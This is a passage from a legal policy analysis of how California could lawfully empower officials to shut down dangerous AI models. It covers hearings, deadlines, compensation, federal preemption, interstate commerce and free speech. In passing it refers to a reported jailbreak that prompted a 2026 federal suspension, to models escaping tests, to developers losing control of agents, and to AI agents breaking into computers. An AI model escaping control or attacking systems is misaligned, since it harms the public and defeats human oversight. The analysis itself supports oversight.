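The **risk of a mistake** is also high, because evaluators can disagree. In the racing case, a laboratory test had reduced that risk. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let regulators suspend an indicted banker and take up to 90 days to review the decision, and there a grand jury's indictment had reduced the risk. An IVO's finding could do the same for an AI model, if the IVO reached it without pressure from the state.

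When the official asks the developer how it plans to deal with the threat, the official could also explain what the state believes and hear the developer's response before signing the order. This extra safeguard would take little effort and would catch the crudest errors, such as an order naming the wrong model or a model that the developer has already switched off. A full hearing with experts would reduce errors much more, but nobody could prepare one in an afternoon.

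The government's interest in preventing mass death is as strong as any a court could consider, but only if waiting would make the harm more likely. That is much easier to show for an ongoing attack than for a model that escaped a test last week and is now switched off. If the Legislature defined "major loss-of-control event" broadly, some shutdown orders would probably fail for this reason, even though the power itself was constitutional.

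Urgency was central to a recent AI case. In February and March 2026, the federal government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held in August that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment, which applies the same due process rule to federal officials. The court found a serious risk of error and no urgency that could justify skipping a hearing. Immediately after the ban, the Department of War was still trying to close a contract with the company, which undermined any claim of emergency. Judge Rita Lin had already found in a preliminary ruling in March that the ban came with "absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process", as quoted in Chambers' *The Department’s War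 with Anthropic*.

California's proposal would at least provide a hearing after the shutdown. A state agency would have trouble defending an order to shut down a model as an imminent threat if the agency were still using that model for its own work.

### The federal shutdown of June 2026

American officials have already stopped a leading model once, with very little process. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards, Amazon's chief executive had passed the finding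 to the Treasury Secretary, and the order followed within about a day.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company received only verbal evidence. Anthropic said it had seen the technique in question used to find a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but without written reasons, outsiders could not check its account against the government's.

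Commerce then eased the order in stages. By 27 June it had allowed trusted cyber defenders to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Rasser dates the return of Fable 5 to 30 June, while Moon (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, gives 1 July. Legion LegalTech, a customer, filed the first lawsuit 11 days after the order and a week before the shutdown ended, arguing that Commerce had no legal authority for the order.

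An 18-day shutdown can end before an ordinary lawsuit makes much progress, so deadlines matter. This one began on a Friday evening, when most courts had closed, and two "court days" would have run until Tuesday. A California statute should therefore count its deadlines in hours or calendar days.

The customer's lawsuit raises the question of who else may challenge an order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no due process right to a hearing before the government decertified their home, because the harm to them was indirect. Customers of a halted model would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing either. The Legislature could still let them give evidence, because a hospital, for example, knows more than the state or the developer about what happens to its patients when the model stops.

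Rasser argues that even if the government's technical case was sound, the government needed a structured process and a proportionate remedy. Under California's proposal, a disputed jailbreak would more naturally lead to a corrective-action order, because Anthropic could have contested both that the threat was imminent and that the company was failing to address it.

### Deadlines in other emergency powers

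Mine inspectors, food regulators and aviation officials can all stop something dangerous before a hearing. Their statutes differ most in how soon the owner gets a hearing and what happens if the government misses the deadline.

| Power | When the owner gets a hearing or ruling | What ends the order |
|---|---|---|
| Closing part of a mine for imminent danger | Owner has 30 days to apply; a review commission must then offer a hearing "forthwith" | An inspector finds the danger gone, or the commission rules; no temporary relief |
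| Closing a surface mine | Ruling on temporary relief within 5 days of a request | Expires after 30 days unless there is a public hearing at or near the site |
| Ordering a food recall | Informal hearing within 2 days of the order | The regulator withdraws it; no automatic expiry |
| Detaining suspect food | Hearing and ruling within 5 days of an appeal | Lapses if the regulator misses that deadline; otherwise lasts 30 days at most |
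| Suspending an aviation certificate at once | Owner has 48 hours to dispute the emergency; ruling within 5 days of the request | The transportation safety board suspends or reverses it; full appeal due within 60 days |

The mine-safety law is the harshest on the owner. Until the hearing is over, neither the commission nor a court may temporarily lift an imminent-danger order, even if the order looks weak. That makes some sense for one tunnel where a roof might fall, but it would be much harder to justify for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

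The food recall law resembles California's proposal in another way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, only the head of the agency can order a recall. Congress created this power in 2011, but the FDA did not use it until 2018, when it ordered the recall of a herbal product contaminated with salmonella. Companies nearly always agree to a recall before an order is necessary. A shutdown power might likewise have most of its effect through phone calls that never lead to an order.

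Aviation law is the most useful model because it already has equivalents of both of California's orders. Normally, a pilot or airline that appeals can keep flying until the appeal is decided, much as a developer could keep operating under a corrective-action order. The Federal Aviation Administration can end that right by declaring an emergency, but the pilot or airline can then ask the safety board to review the declaration separately from the appeal. In that review, the board decides only whether the matter is too urgent to wait, not whether the pilot or airline broke the rules.

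California could copy this. If a judge found that the danger was real but not urgent, the shutdown order would become a corrective-action order and the model could run while the case continued. An official would then gain little by exaggerating an emergency.

### What a California statute would have to settle

**Written findings** should come with the order. Mine inspectors working underground must describe the danger in detail and identify the area they are closing. A California official could write a page naming the model, the threat, the main evidence and the reason a narrower measure would not work. The state could file a fuller record within a day, but it should not be able to replace its original reasons with better ones. In the supply-chain case, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

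A **hearing deadline** of about three days would be realistic. The FDA's two-day deadline suits disputes over whether food is contaminated, but a judge reviewing a model may need to hear from engineers on both sides. California judges can appoint their own experts, and the courts could keep a list of experts who have agreed to be available at short notice. The first hearing should cover only whether the order should stay in force for now, with a full hearing some weeks later.

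The **burden of proof** should fall on the state, because it holds the evidence that led to the order and the developer can't easily prove that a model is safe. The standard of proof is harder to set. A "credible reason" may be enough for an official acting in an emergency, but the hearing would be almost pointless if the judge applied the same standard. Requiring proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not would be too strict when the possible loss is huge. A workable rule would make the state prove its underlying facts by a preponderance of the evidence (for example, that agents are still running outside the company's control), and then show that those facts create a serious and immediate risk.

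The statute should also tell the judge to decide whether the threat still exists at the time of review, because a justified order can become unnecessary within days if the developer fixes the fault. Whether the official had good grounds for issuing the order matters mainly for compensation.

**Deference** is how far a judge accepts the state's view instead of reaching an independent one. When California courts review agency decisions, they sometimes weigh the evidence themselves and sometimes ask only whether substantial evidence supports the agency, depending on the right at stake. Lawyers could spend the whole three days arguing over which approach applies. It would be better for the court to give some weight to the state's technical forecast, if the state's experts had written it down before the order, and none to the state's view of whether the legal test was met. The federal court in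 Anthropic's case accepted that the government was "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security", but the government lost because the record contained so little evidence to support it.

The state will sometimes have to rely on **secret evidence**, such as instructions for a weapon, details of an unrepaired software flaw or documents that would identify a whistleblower. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms, and a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. A California judge could close the courtroom and let only the developer's lawyers and a few engineers see sensitive documents. Classified federal intelligence would be more difficult, because state courts have no established system for handling it. If federal officials would not release even a summary,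 the state should have to prove its case without that evidence.

Automatic expiry is the strongest protection against delay by the state, but it is riskier for AI models than for food. Under the food-detention rule, a missed deadline releases at most a few pallets of food, but a dangerous model should not be released because a clerk filed a document late. The shutdown order could instead lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and the judge could grant one more day if the court had caused the delay. If the developer asked for extra time, the order should stay in force while the developer prepared.

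**Renewal** needs similar limits. Each extension might last up to 14 days and require current evidence, including what the developer had repaired and why that was not enough. A danger can outlast any fixed number of extensions, so it would be more sensible to make each extension harder for the state to obtain than to cap the number, and to bar the state from issuing a new order on facts that a judge had already rejected. Judges should also be able to narrow an order when they extend it. In June, Commerce took two weeks to restore cyber defenders' access, and a judge might have asked about them at the first hearing.

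### Compensation for a mistaken order

When the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy the poultry in 1908, it relied on the owner's right to sue the officials later. Officials can still act that quickly, but the owner's remedy has largely disappeared. Federal civil-rights law does not allow a damages claim against a state, and officials are generally immune unless they broke clearly established law. California law also gives its officials broad immunity for discretionary decisions.

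A developer might instead argue that the state had taken its property for public use, which the Constitution forbids without just compensation. It would probably lose, because courts rarely treat temporary limits on dangerous activity as a taking. In *Customer Co. v. City of Sacramento* (1995), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to a shop that police had damaged with tear gas while catching a suspect. In 2022 a state appeals court rejected similar claims from restaurants and gyms that had closed under COVID-19 orders.

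A legislature can't settle by declaration whether a shutdown takes private property. Initiative 25-0034, the proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, describes itself as an exercise of the police power that "does not take private property for public use", but a court would still look at what the state had actually done. The Legislature can, however, choose to pay compensation when the Constitution doesn't require it.

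The argument for compensating the company is that the public benefits from caution while one company bears the cost. The prospect of a bill would also make officials check their evidence. But a ten-day halt might cost the state $1.85 billion, and an official facing a bill that large could wait too long to order one.

Compensation should not depend on whether the catastrophe happened, because most justified orders will turn out to have prevented nothing. A fairer rule would compensate a developer only if a court found that the official had no credible reason to act, given the information available at the time, or had kept the order in force after the reason disappeared. The state could still limit payment to the refunds the developer owed its customers and the cost of the lawsuit. A wronged company would then recover much less than it lost, but probably more than it would now.

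### Asking a judge first

Civil-liberties critics object that an official can punish a company before anyone neutral has checked the reasons, and that review afterwards may come too late to matter. They fear abuse like that in the supply-chain case, where the court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Anthropic needed 27 days from the first of those actions to win even a preliminary ruling, and six months to win the case. A governor who wanted to hurt a company could do a lot of damage in 27 days. Users would also lose access to the model, including those who rely on it to write and publish, which raises free-speech claims.

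The argument for holding the hearing after the shutdown is that a model could cause harm before a judge ruled, for example if thieves were copying its weights over a fast connection. But the state would also take time to decide, so the strength of this argument depends on how much longer a judge would take.

The wait for court review need not be long. California courts must already have a judge available at all hours to issue emergency protective orders in domestic violence cases, often by phone. Judges can also grant a temporary restraining order without the other side present if serious harm would occur before a normal hearing. Cases that need expertise could go to a specialist judge, as they do in medical licensing. A specialist administrative law judge can suspend a doctor's license without notice in an emergency, and the suspension dissolves if the doctor does not get a hearing within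 20 days.

Excluding the developer from the hearing is seldom justified. Judges hear search-warrant requests in private because a suspect who knew about the search might destroy the evidence. An AI company that the state has questioned for hours already expects the state to act, so its lawyers and an engineer could join by video. The exceptions are when the state suspects someone inside the company or thinks the model can read the company's messages.

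Anthropic prefers to have a judge decide before a shutdown, but even in its June statement it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has a commercial interest in a procedure that keeps its product on sale for longer, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

A rough calculation shows when waiting for a judge is worthwhile. Suppose a genuine threat has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, spread evenly over ten days, and a shutdown would prevent 80% of it. Each hour of delay then adds about $16.7 million in expected harm but avoids about $7.7 million in lost revenue, for a net cost of $9 million. If the judge takes six hours, the net cost of waiting, N, is $54 million. Suppose also that some requests are mistaken, and that the judge would refuse all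 of those and no others. Each refusal saves M, the cost of the shutdown until a later review would have lifted it. If q is the share of requests that are mistaken, waiting is worthwhile when q·M is greater than (1 − q)·N, or when q is above N/(N + M).

| When the danger falls | Later review lifts a mistaken order after | Share of mistaken requests above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten days | 1 day | 23% |
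| Evenly over ten days | 3 days | 9% |
| Evenly over ten days | 10 days | 3% |
| All in the first day | 3 days | 63% |

Fast review after a shutdown weakens the case for requiring a judge's permission beforehand. If California gave developers a hearing within a day, requiring permission first would help only if nearly a quarter or more of the state's requests were mistaken. If review took ten days, the state should get permission first unless it was almost always right or an attack was already under way. Real judges would miss some mistakes and refuse some good requests, so the error rates that would justify requiring permission are higher than these estimates.

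The record of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court suggests that a hurried hearing without the developer would stop very few bad shutdown orders. The court, which considers requests for secret surveillance with only the government present, refused 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure understates the court's influence, because it also changes applications and the government withdraws weak ones.

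A developer could also delay a judge's order by appealing. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires someone to act, but not one that forbids something. Lawyers would argue over which kind a shutdown order is, so a statute based on court orders would need to provide that the shutdown stays in effect during an appeal.

Surveillance law contains a compromise that would suit California better than either extreme. In an emergency, the US attorney general can approve surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. California could let an official stop a model immediately, then require the state to file its evidence within 12 hours and persuade a judge, with the developer present, within 72 hours. The state would have to start the case, so an order could not continue just because a developer was slow to sue or afraid of angering its regulator.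 A dishonest official could still shut a company down for three days, which would cost a company of Anthropic's size more than $500 million. For threats that are serious but not yet under way, the statute could require the official to try to reach a judge first and, if there wasn't time, to explain why in the order.

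## Whether a state may do this under federal law

As of December 2026, no federal statute bars California from creating a shutdown power, and President Trump can't stop the state by executive order. Congress could stop it by passing a law. Unless Congress does, courts would probably uphold the power itself, but a developer could still challenge particular orders. The orders most vulnerable to challenge would be those that stop a model outside California, respond to the information a model gives people, or cut off a federal agency.

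Any shutdown law would face a hostile White House. On 19 November, the day after Newsom released the report, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His administration prefers voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) of 29 September 2026. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord doesn't override state law, because voluntary promises are not federal law.

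A developer could raise its federal objections in federal court instead of a California court. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), companies have been able to ask a federal judge to stop state officials from violating federal law. But federal judges usually stay out of a dispute if the state has already started an enforcement case in its own courts. Requiring California to file its evidence within hours would therefore make a state judge more likely to hear the whole dispute.

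### Preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law. This is called preemption, and it can happen when Congress expressly forbids state rules, when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for them, or when a state rule conflicts with a federal one.

Congress has not expressly forbidden state AI safety laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, although the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

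Older federal laws can still override a state AI law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election videos. The judge relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 would probably not protect a developer from a shutdown order, because it covers information provided by someone else, and a model's output comes at least partly from the developer's own product. It is even less likely to protect a developer whose agent breaks into a computer.

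A developer could also argue that national security is a federal responsibility, and that the federal government used export rules in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline. But those rules control who may receive a technology and don't require a company to keep a model running, so a developer can obey both an export rule and a state shutdown order by switching the model off.

The president has more power to override state law in foreign affairs than in domestic ones. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with presidential agreements with European governments. If Trump signed an AI agreement with China, his lawyers might cite that case against a California order. They would have to show a real conflict between the order and the agreement, and a general wish to stay ahead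 of China would probably not be enough.

### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and tells federal agencies to act against state AI laws that conflict with that policy. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". It directs federal officials, who must find their legal authority outside the order.

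The order gives them several jobs:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Agencies must consider withholding grants from states with such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
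- White House advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The FCC provision concerns disclosure rules and the FTC provision concerns demands that a model give false answers, so neither has much to do with a shutdown order. The FCC also regulates telecommunications and, as Bullock points out, AI is not a telecommunications service. A group of state attorneys general made a similar objection in a letter to the agency, according to JD Supra's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*. If the FCC nevertheless preempted state disclosure rules, California could lose some of the incident reports an official would need before giving an order.

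The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but its claim is too broad about agencies, which can override state law if Congress has given them the authority. Congress has not clearly given any agency that authority for AI safety.

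Grants give the White House more practical leverage. The order's first target is a $42.45 billion broadband program. Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion of that is for purposes other than building networks. California's original share of the program was about $1.9 billion, which is small for a state that spends more than $300 billion a year. Other grants put more money at risk, since Washington gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. States that lose money over an unrelated policy have a decent chance of winning it back in court, but that can take years. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Department of Transportation could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

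Officials were slow to carry out the order. Commerce missed its March deadline for the list, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). By June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) had reported that the FTC's statement was more than two months late and that the FCC was held up waiting for Commerce.

The Justice Department's one notable move in court has been to join a lawsuit against Colorado. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state on 9 April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems. The department asked to join two weeks later, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that an order then paused enforcement while Colorado legislators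 introduced a replacement bill. xAI made free-speech and interstate-commerce claims, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the department's complaint as resting on equal protection, the rule against unjustified discrimination by a state. That argument wouldn't work against a shutdown order, which doesn't treat people differently by race or sex.

No federal suit against SB 53 appears to have been filed. A leaked draft of the executive order criticized the act by name, but the final version mentions only Colorado's law. Bullock thought this change made a challenge to SB 53 "merely probable" instead of almost certain. xAI has sued California over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A judge refused to block that law, and xAI appealed.

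### Bills before Congress

Congress can do what the president can't, and its members disagree about whether to replace state laws or add to them.

| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| House draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026 | Bars state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Sets a minimum that states can exceed |
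| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Also sets a federal minimum |

The House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would weaken California's plan the most, and it offers no obvious replacement for the shutdown power. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft's wording, and its effect on California would depend heavily on what "development" means. California could argue that an order to withdraw a public chatbot regulates the model's use rather than its development. An order to stop an internal test like those in which OpenAI lost control of its agents would be much harder to defend. The draft might also preempt the duty to build and test a risk containment protocol before release.

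General laws would be more likely to survive the House draft, because they don't target AI. The state's suit against OpenAI, announced in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), relies on such laws. If Congress passed the draft with this wording, the attorney general could still ask a judge to stop a dangerous model, but the state couldn't stop it before going to court.

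*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. Californians would then depend on federal officials being willing to act. The two November proposals would leave the state free to go further. The Bureau of AI notes that Representative Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, describes the act as a floor and not a ceiling.

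Even a federal minimum standard could lead to disputes over state orders if Congress drafted it carelessly. If a federal official approved a repaired model for release while California's order was still in force, the developer would argue that the approval overrode the order. Federal approval doesn't always override state law, though. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though federal regulators had approved it. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in the act that it preserves state emergency orders.

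None of these proposals is law, and a preemption bill would normally need 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature. California can reasonably legislate now, but it should write the shutdown power to work without the planning duties, in case Congress later removes them.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long read this as a limit on the states too, even when Congress has not acted. The main purpose of this doctrine, known as the dormant commerce clause, is to stop a state from favoring its own businesses over those of other states.

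The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns or lose the California market. The producers admitted that the law didn't discriminate against them, but argued that a state may not control business beyond its borders. The Supreme Court rejected any general rule against state laws with effects in other states and upheld the law.

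*Ross* helps California because a shutdown order would treat San Francisco companies the same as any others, and would burden them most. But the decision leaves in place two relevant limits on state power.

A state law can fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), and six of the nine justices in *Ross* were willing to keep it for laws that don't discriminate. Bullock thinks state AI safety laws would probably pass this test, partly because *Pike* itself recognized safety as a traditional subject for the states. But that view concerns laws that mostly require plans and disclosures, and a shutdown order costing $185 million a day, largely in sales to people outside California, is a far heavier burden.

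The Court has also struck down safety rules when their benefits looked weak. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), it rejected Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers because the state couldn't show that they were more dangerous than the trucks it allowed. A developer would compare its service to a national trucking network and argue that one state can't block it. California's answer would depend on its evidence. A serious chance of mass casualties in Los Angeles would justify a very large burden on interstate commerce, but a disputed test result might not.

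The second limit concerns transactions that have no connection to the state. In *Ross* the Court distinguished California's pork rule, which applied only to meat sold in California, from an earlier Illinois law that could have blocked a company takeover even if none of the company's shareholders lived in Illinois. An order to stop a model everywhere looks more like the Illinois law, because it would also stop a Texas company from selling to a customer in Ohio.

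California may be unable to regulate what a company does in other states, even if the company has a presence in California. A state law once required art sellers who lived in California to pay the artist 5% of the sale price, even when the sale took place elsewhere. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state could not apply the law to sales outside its borders. *Ross* weakened that decision but did not overrule it.

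A shutdown order is easier to defend than the art law if the dangerous conduct happens in California. Ordering engineers in San Francisco to shut down a faulty model regulates what they do in the state, just as closing a contaminated food plant there would, even if the plant ships to all 50 states. For a developer based elsewhere, California would have to base its authority on harm reaching the state. The Supreme Court accepted in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911) that a state may punish acts outside its borders if they were intended to cause harm within the state and did. But a loss of control is usually an accident, and the order would come before the harm.

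Confining the order to users in California would avoid most of these objections, but it would also lose much of the benefit. The model would stay available in the rest of the country, where about eight in nine Americans live. An AI agent working for a customer in Nevada could still break into a hospital's computers in Fresno. Some Californians would also get around the block, as users did in Italy. The narrower order makes sense when the people at risk are the users themselves, such as patients receiving dangerous medical advice.

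| Where the developer is based | Order covering users in California | Order stopping the model everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| California | Easy to defend and enforce | Defensible as control of conduct in the state; enforceable against its offices and managers |
| Another state | Easy to defend; enforceable through its business in California | Open to serious challenge; the state may need a court elsewhere to help |
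| Another country | Easy to defend; enforceable mainly against app stores and hosts | Little prospect of enforcement unless the company has staff or assets in the United States |

To enforce an order against an out-of-state company, California would first need a court with authority over the company. Selling a service to many Californians usually gives the state's courts that authority in a dispute about the service. Other states must generally respect a final court judgment, but an official's emergency order isn't one, and a dangerous model could run for days while lawyers sought help in another state, such as Tennessee. California has more leverage through the company's need to keep doing business in the state.

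States already use their own laws against AI companies based elsewhere. On 14 October, eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If several states also had shutdown powers, the most cautious one would in effect decide for all of them. Developers could fairly object to that, but the usual complaint about conflicting rules would not apply, because a company could obey every order by leaving the model off.

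The Legislature could improve an order's chances of being upheld by requiring the official to state how the threat would reach people or property in California. The official could then limit the halt at first to conduct and users in the state, and widen it only if the danger would otherwise remain.

### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts state action against expression, and developers would argue that running a model is expression. Their best recent authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it chooses which posts to show according to its own standards. A developer also chooses what its model should and shouldn't say, and trains the model accordingly.

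But *Moody* concerned companies enforcing their own editorial rules, and the Court did not decide what happens when an algorithm only responds to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that handing decisions to an AI tool might mean no human had made an expressive choice. A model that produces an answer its developer never imagined and would have forbidden is a good example.

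Lower courts have not settled whether AI output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive information. In *Kohls*, the court struck down a California law against deceptive election content on free-speech grounds. But that case involved a person who had used AI to make a political parody, so there was an obvious human speaker.

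Courts will probably protect much of what people do with AI models, either as the user's own speech or as information the user has a right to read. A shutdown order would interrupt millions of lawful conversations, so the important issue is why the state stopped the model.

If California shuts down a model because of dangerous conduct, it has a strong precedent in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials closed a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure didn't raise a First Amendment problem, even though it stopped the sale of books, because the state was responding to illegal conduct unrelated to the books. That reasoning fits well if an AI agent breaks into a bank's computers and the state shuts down the model it runs on, even though the shutdown would also stop a chatbot that uses the same model.

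An order to shut down a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is harder to defend, because the danger comes from the information in the model's answers. A court would probably treat the order as a content-based restriction on speech, which the state can usually defend only by showing that it is necessary for a compelling purpose. Preventing a pandemic is certainly a compelling purpose, and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful activities. But the state would still have to explain why it needed to shut down the whole model.

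If California blocked only a model's answers about biology, it would restrict much less lawful speech than if it shut down the whole model, but it would also make it obvious that the state objects to particular content. A full shutdown would look more neutral. The narrower order is still the better choice, because a court that accepted the danger would want the state to use the least restrictive measure that worked.

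A developer would also call the order a prior restraint, which stops expression before it occurs instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order closing a scandal sheet as a public nuisance. Minnesota objected to what the paper had printed and might print next, so if California halted a model over its attacks on computers, *Arcara* would be the closer precedent. If California did object to content, a line of cases beginning with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would require it to go to court quickly and prove its case, much as a 72-hour hearing rule would.

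Two disputes over TikTok show how much a government's reason for a shutdown matters. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that would shut down the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, but accepted Congress's concern about China collecting data on 170 million Americans. In 2023, a federal judge had blocked Montana's TikTok ban, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on foreign affairs. California would need to base its case on evidence of risks to safety within the state and avoid arguments about foreign rivals.

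Publishing model weights raises a separate free-speech issue. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the program's source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt court review. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding on any court, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

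The case for protecting weights is weaker than it was for Bernstein's program. The panel stressed that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and it did not hold that all software is expressive. Nobody reads a trillion numbers for their meaning, but researchers do study weights and share their work by publishing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court treated a program for copying protected DVDs as speech but allowed a ban because of what the code could do.

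An order forbidding a developer to release a model's weights, or telling a website to take them down, would raise a First Amendment problem because it restricts publication. The state's justification for such an order would also be weaker once copies were circulating. An order to stop running a hosted model would avoid this problem, since it wouldn't prevent anyone from publishing.

The Justice Department may side with the developers. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* predicts that it will argue that model outputs are expressive and that state safety requirements restrict them based on their content, possibly in a challenge to SB 53. If that argument succeeded, it would also threaten federal power over AI. A developer could have used it against the Commerce Department's order in June.

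### Models that federal agencies use

A state may not regulate the federal government's own operations or single out its suppliers for worse treatment. This principle, called intergovernmental immunity, goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. It is relevant here because the federal government relies on commercial AI. Alston & Bird notes that Anthropic supplied models to the Pentagon under a contract before their dispute over safety settings.

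The rule doesn't make every federal contractor immune from state law. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court let the state impose labeling and reporting rules on companies that sold liquor to military bases, although the rules could raise the military's costs. California would argue that a shutdown order is a similar general safety rule because it affects every customer, including any federal ones.

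Stopping a service altogether is different from making it more expensive. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the federal appeals court for California considered a state law that would have phased out private detention centers, which immigration authorities relied on for nearly all their detention in the state. The court held that the law was probably invalid because it would let California override the federal government's decisions about how to do its work. If the Navy were using a model to plan operations, a state order to shut down the model would raise the same objection, and judges would be even less willing to side with the state.

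The federal government could also create a direct conflict with a state shutdown order. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to put national defense contracts ahead of its other work. If the president ordered a developer to keep a model running for the military, that order would override the state's for military use. The state order might still bar the developer from reopening the service to everyone else.

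The simplest solution is to exempt copies of the model that run on federal systems or that the developer keeps separately for federal agencies. This would be consistent with SB 53, which excludes lawful federal activity. An agency that used the ordinary commercial service would lose access along with everyone else, but if it told the state that the model was essential to its work, the official could exempt that use while the agency switched to something else.

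Under the exemption, California could not stop a copy on a military network, even if it had the same fault as the copy the state had just shut down. The state could only warn the agency running it. Cal OES should therefore send its evidence to federal officials when it gives the order, or earlier if there is time. They may know something about the threat that the state does not, and only they can stop the copies under federal control.

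## How other shutdown powers are designed

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models but let them decide when to do so. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Members of Congress have since proposed giving that decision to a federal official, and Anthropic would give it to a judge. The European Commission can already make a developer take a model off the European market.

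### SB 1047 and the veto

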